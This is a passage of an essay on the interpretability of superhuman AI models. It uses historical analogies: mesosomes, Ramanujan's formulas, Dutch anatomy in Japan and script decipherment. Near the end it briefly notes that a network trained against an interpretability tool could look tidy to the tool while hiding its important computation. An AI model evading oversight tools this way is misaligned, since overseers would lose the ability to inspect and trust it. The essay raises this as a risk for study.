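The grid is also a known-answer test. Its makers draw it large enough to see, then shrink it photographically until it is too small to make out. They know what the microscope should show because they drew the letters themselves.

The argument works only if the methods are independent. From the 1950s, microbiologists in many laboratories saw folded pouches in bacteria under electron microscopes. They called the pouches mesosomes and proposed functions for them. By the 1980s, most specialists had concluded that mesosomes were damage caused by the chemicals used to prepare the cells, because the pouches largely disappeared when researchers froze the bacteria quickly instead.

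Suppose each of two methods reports a false structure 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If a shared preparation step causes eight of those ten percentage points, both are wrong about 8% of the time, so the second method adds almost nothing.

Two sparse autoencoders are like two electron microscopes in laboratories that use the same chemicals. A sparse autoencoder and an intervention differ more, but they still share a step if the intervention uses a direction from the autoencoder. A better comparison would start one analysis from the network's parameters and the other from its choice of moves, without sharing intermediate results. Labeling could be another shared step. If the same person describes the results of both methods, the descriptions may agree because of that person's expectations.

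Hacking's argument also supports only the claim that something exists. Biologists could be sure that dense bodies were real before they knew what the bodies did. Likewise, researchers wouldn't learn what a feature means from agreement between methods.

### Ramanujan's formulas

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920 at the age of 32, leaving notebooks with more than 3,000 results and almost no proofs. Other mathematicians spent decades proving them. Bruce Berndt, who published a five-volume edition of the notebooks between 1985 and 1998, estimated that only five to ten of the results were seriously wrong.

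That record is a good reason to take an unproved formula of Ramanujan's seriously, but he was less reliable on some subjects than others. His early work on prime numbers contained serious errors because he didn't know enough about functions of complex numbers. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who brought him to England, could find the errors because that theory already existed. Ramanujan's overall record didn't reveal this weakness, much as KataGo's didn't reveal its weakness with rings.

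Mathematicians also added to Ramanujan's results. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers. Ramanujan noticed in a table of values, and then proved, that the number of partitions of 4, 9, 14 and so on is always divisible by 5. His proof didn't show how to sort the partitions into five equal groups. In 1944 Freeman Dyson defined the rank of a partition as its largest part minus its number of parts, and suggested that sorting partitions by the remainder when the rank is divided by 5 would give the equal groups.

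| Partition of 4 | Rank | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 + 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 |

Each remainder appears once. Dyson couldn't prove that the groups are always equal, but Oliver Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved it in 1954. Mathematicians had been certain of the divisibility for decades, and the rank helped to explain it.

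Ramanujan's mock theta functions are even more like a machine's concept. In his last letter to Hardy, he gave 17 examples and a vague description, but no precise definition. Mathematicians proved many facts about the examples without knowing what they had in common. In 2002 Sander Zwegers showed that adding a particular missing piece to each one produces a well-understood kind of symmetric function. This gave mathematicians a definition they could use to find new examples. Physicists have since used such functions to count the states of black holes. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles were in the same position as mathematicians before 2002, with examples of a concept but no statement of it.

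Zwegers's explanation came 82 years after the letter, so failing to find a good explanation of a machine's concept within a few years would be only weak evidence that the concept is alien.

### Dutch learning in Japan

For more than two centuries, the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade in Japan, so Japanese scholars who wanted to learn European science had to rely largely on Dutch books. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku watched a dissection in Edo, now Tokyo, and each brought a copy of the same Dutch anatomy book. They could read very little of it, but its pictures matched the organs in front of them, while the accounts they had learned from Chinese medicine did not.

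They soon began to translate the book with a few colleagues, working out many words from context, and published the translation in 1774. Like the pots on Blegen's tablet, the bodies gave the translators something to compare the book with that its author hadn't supplied. They also had to coin terms, including *shinkei* for "nerve", which is still the ordinary Japanese word.

Other Japanese readers went beyond their sources. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour from a patient under general anaesthesia. He combined European surgical methods with a herbal drug developed from East Asian medicine. Surgeons in Europe and America didn't adopt general anaesthesia until the 1840s.

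### Bronze and steel

The critics in Chiang's story compare human science to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools are readily available. The comparison fits people who ignore the better tools and carry on with their own research, but the story's scholars take those tools apart to find out how they work.

Japanese metalworkers did something similar. They already cast bronze cannon, and around 1850 engineers in the domain of Saga used the description in a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron ones, without a foreign adviser. Their first attempts failed, but they eventually made guns that worked. A badly cast gun cracks or bursts, so they could tell whether they had understood the manual. They also gained the ability to make more guns without depending on a seller, which they wouldn't have gained by buying them.

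Research into bronze can still be worthwhile when steel is available, if it leads somewhere the owners of steel haven't looked. The story's editor imagines a therapy that metahumans might never think to develop, which would gradually raise ordinary minds to the metahuman level. Hanaoka's anaesthetic gives this idea some support, since it came partly from an older medical tradition that most European surgeons didn't know. But Europeans also wanted painless surgery and found their own method without him.

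The Japanese case also suggests that people mostly decipher a more advanced source when they have no one to teach them. After 1868 the new government hired foreign experts and sent students abroad, and deciphering Dutch books soon became less important. If machines become good teachers, people may likewise stop interpreting them to learn chemistry or chess. They would still need some way to check the lessons, as Sugita and Maeno checked their Dutch anatomy book against a dissected body.

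### How much of science is already like this

In the 2020 essay that finds hermeneutics in ordinary physics, 4gravitons adds that it isn't enough for the truth to be "out there", because scientists also have to get it into a form they can hold in their heads and use. Ramanujan's table of partitions fits this description, since the pattern was already in the numbers but someone still had to notice it.

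A commenter on the essay extended the comparison to the public. The commenter had studied some physics and could follow the research papers, but had no particle collider or specialist training. For such readers, the commenter wrote, "The metahumans have arrived and you are one of them."

The comment describes a different activity from the physicist's own. Amateurs trying to understand a paper, unlike the physicist, mostly can't test their reading on a new case, but they can ask someone who understands the paper to correct them. Interpreters of a superhuman chess engine can run new tests but have no expert to ask.

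If interpretation in this broad sense disqualified an inquiry from being science, much of theoretical physics would be disqualified too. But this resemblance to physics doesn't make interpretability reliable, since Kircher was also interpreting when he mistranslated Egyptian hieroglyphs.

### Where the analogy fails

The texts in these cases all had human authors, whereas a network's internal activity has no author who was trying to communicate. Ventris could guess that the tablets listed towns, children and totals because palace clerks in any country would have reasons to record them. Champollion could expect a king's name on a monument. Ramanujan wrote in notation that Hardy could read, and he chose problems that other mathematicians found interesting.

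The difference is smaller for some models than for others. Language models learn from human writing, so many of their features may correspond to things people talk about. AlphaZero trained on no human games, but it shares the rules and the board with human players, much as the Japanese physicians shared human anatomy with the Dutch book's author. A model trained on raw measurements of something nobody understands would have less in common with its interpreters and would probably be harder to interpret.

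The telescope and the microscope avoid the problem of authorship because people used them to study nature. But astronomers never had to worry that Jupiter's moons would change to suit the telescope. If developers train a network to score well on an interpretability tool, its activity may look tidy when measured with the tool while the important computation happens where the tool can't detect it.

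Interpretation also looks more successful in hindsight than it was, because people remember the decipherments that worked. Scholars and amateurs have published more than 100 claimed readings of the Indus script, from Bronze Age South Asia, and specialists have accepted none of them. Many of the readings contradict one another, so nearly all must be wrong, however convincing each one looked to its author. Specialists can now see how Kircher went wrong because the Rosetta Stone turned up and Champollion used it to decipher hieroglyphs. Nobody knows whether similar evidence will turn up for a superhuman model.
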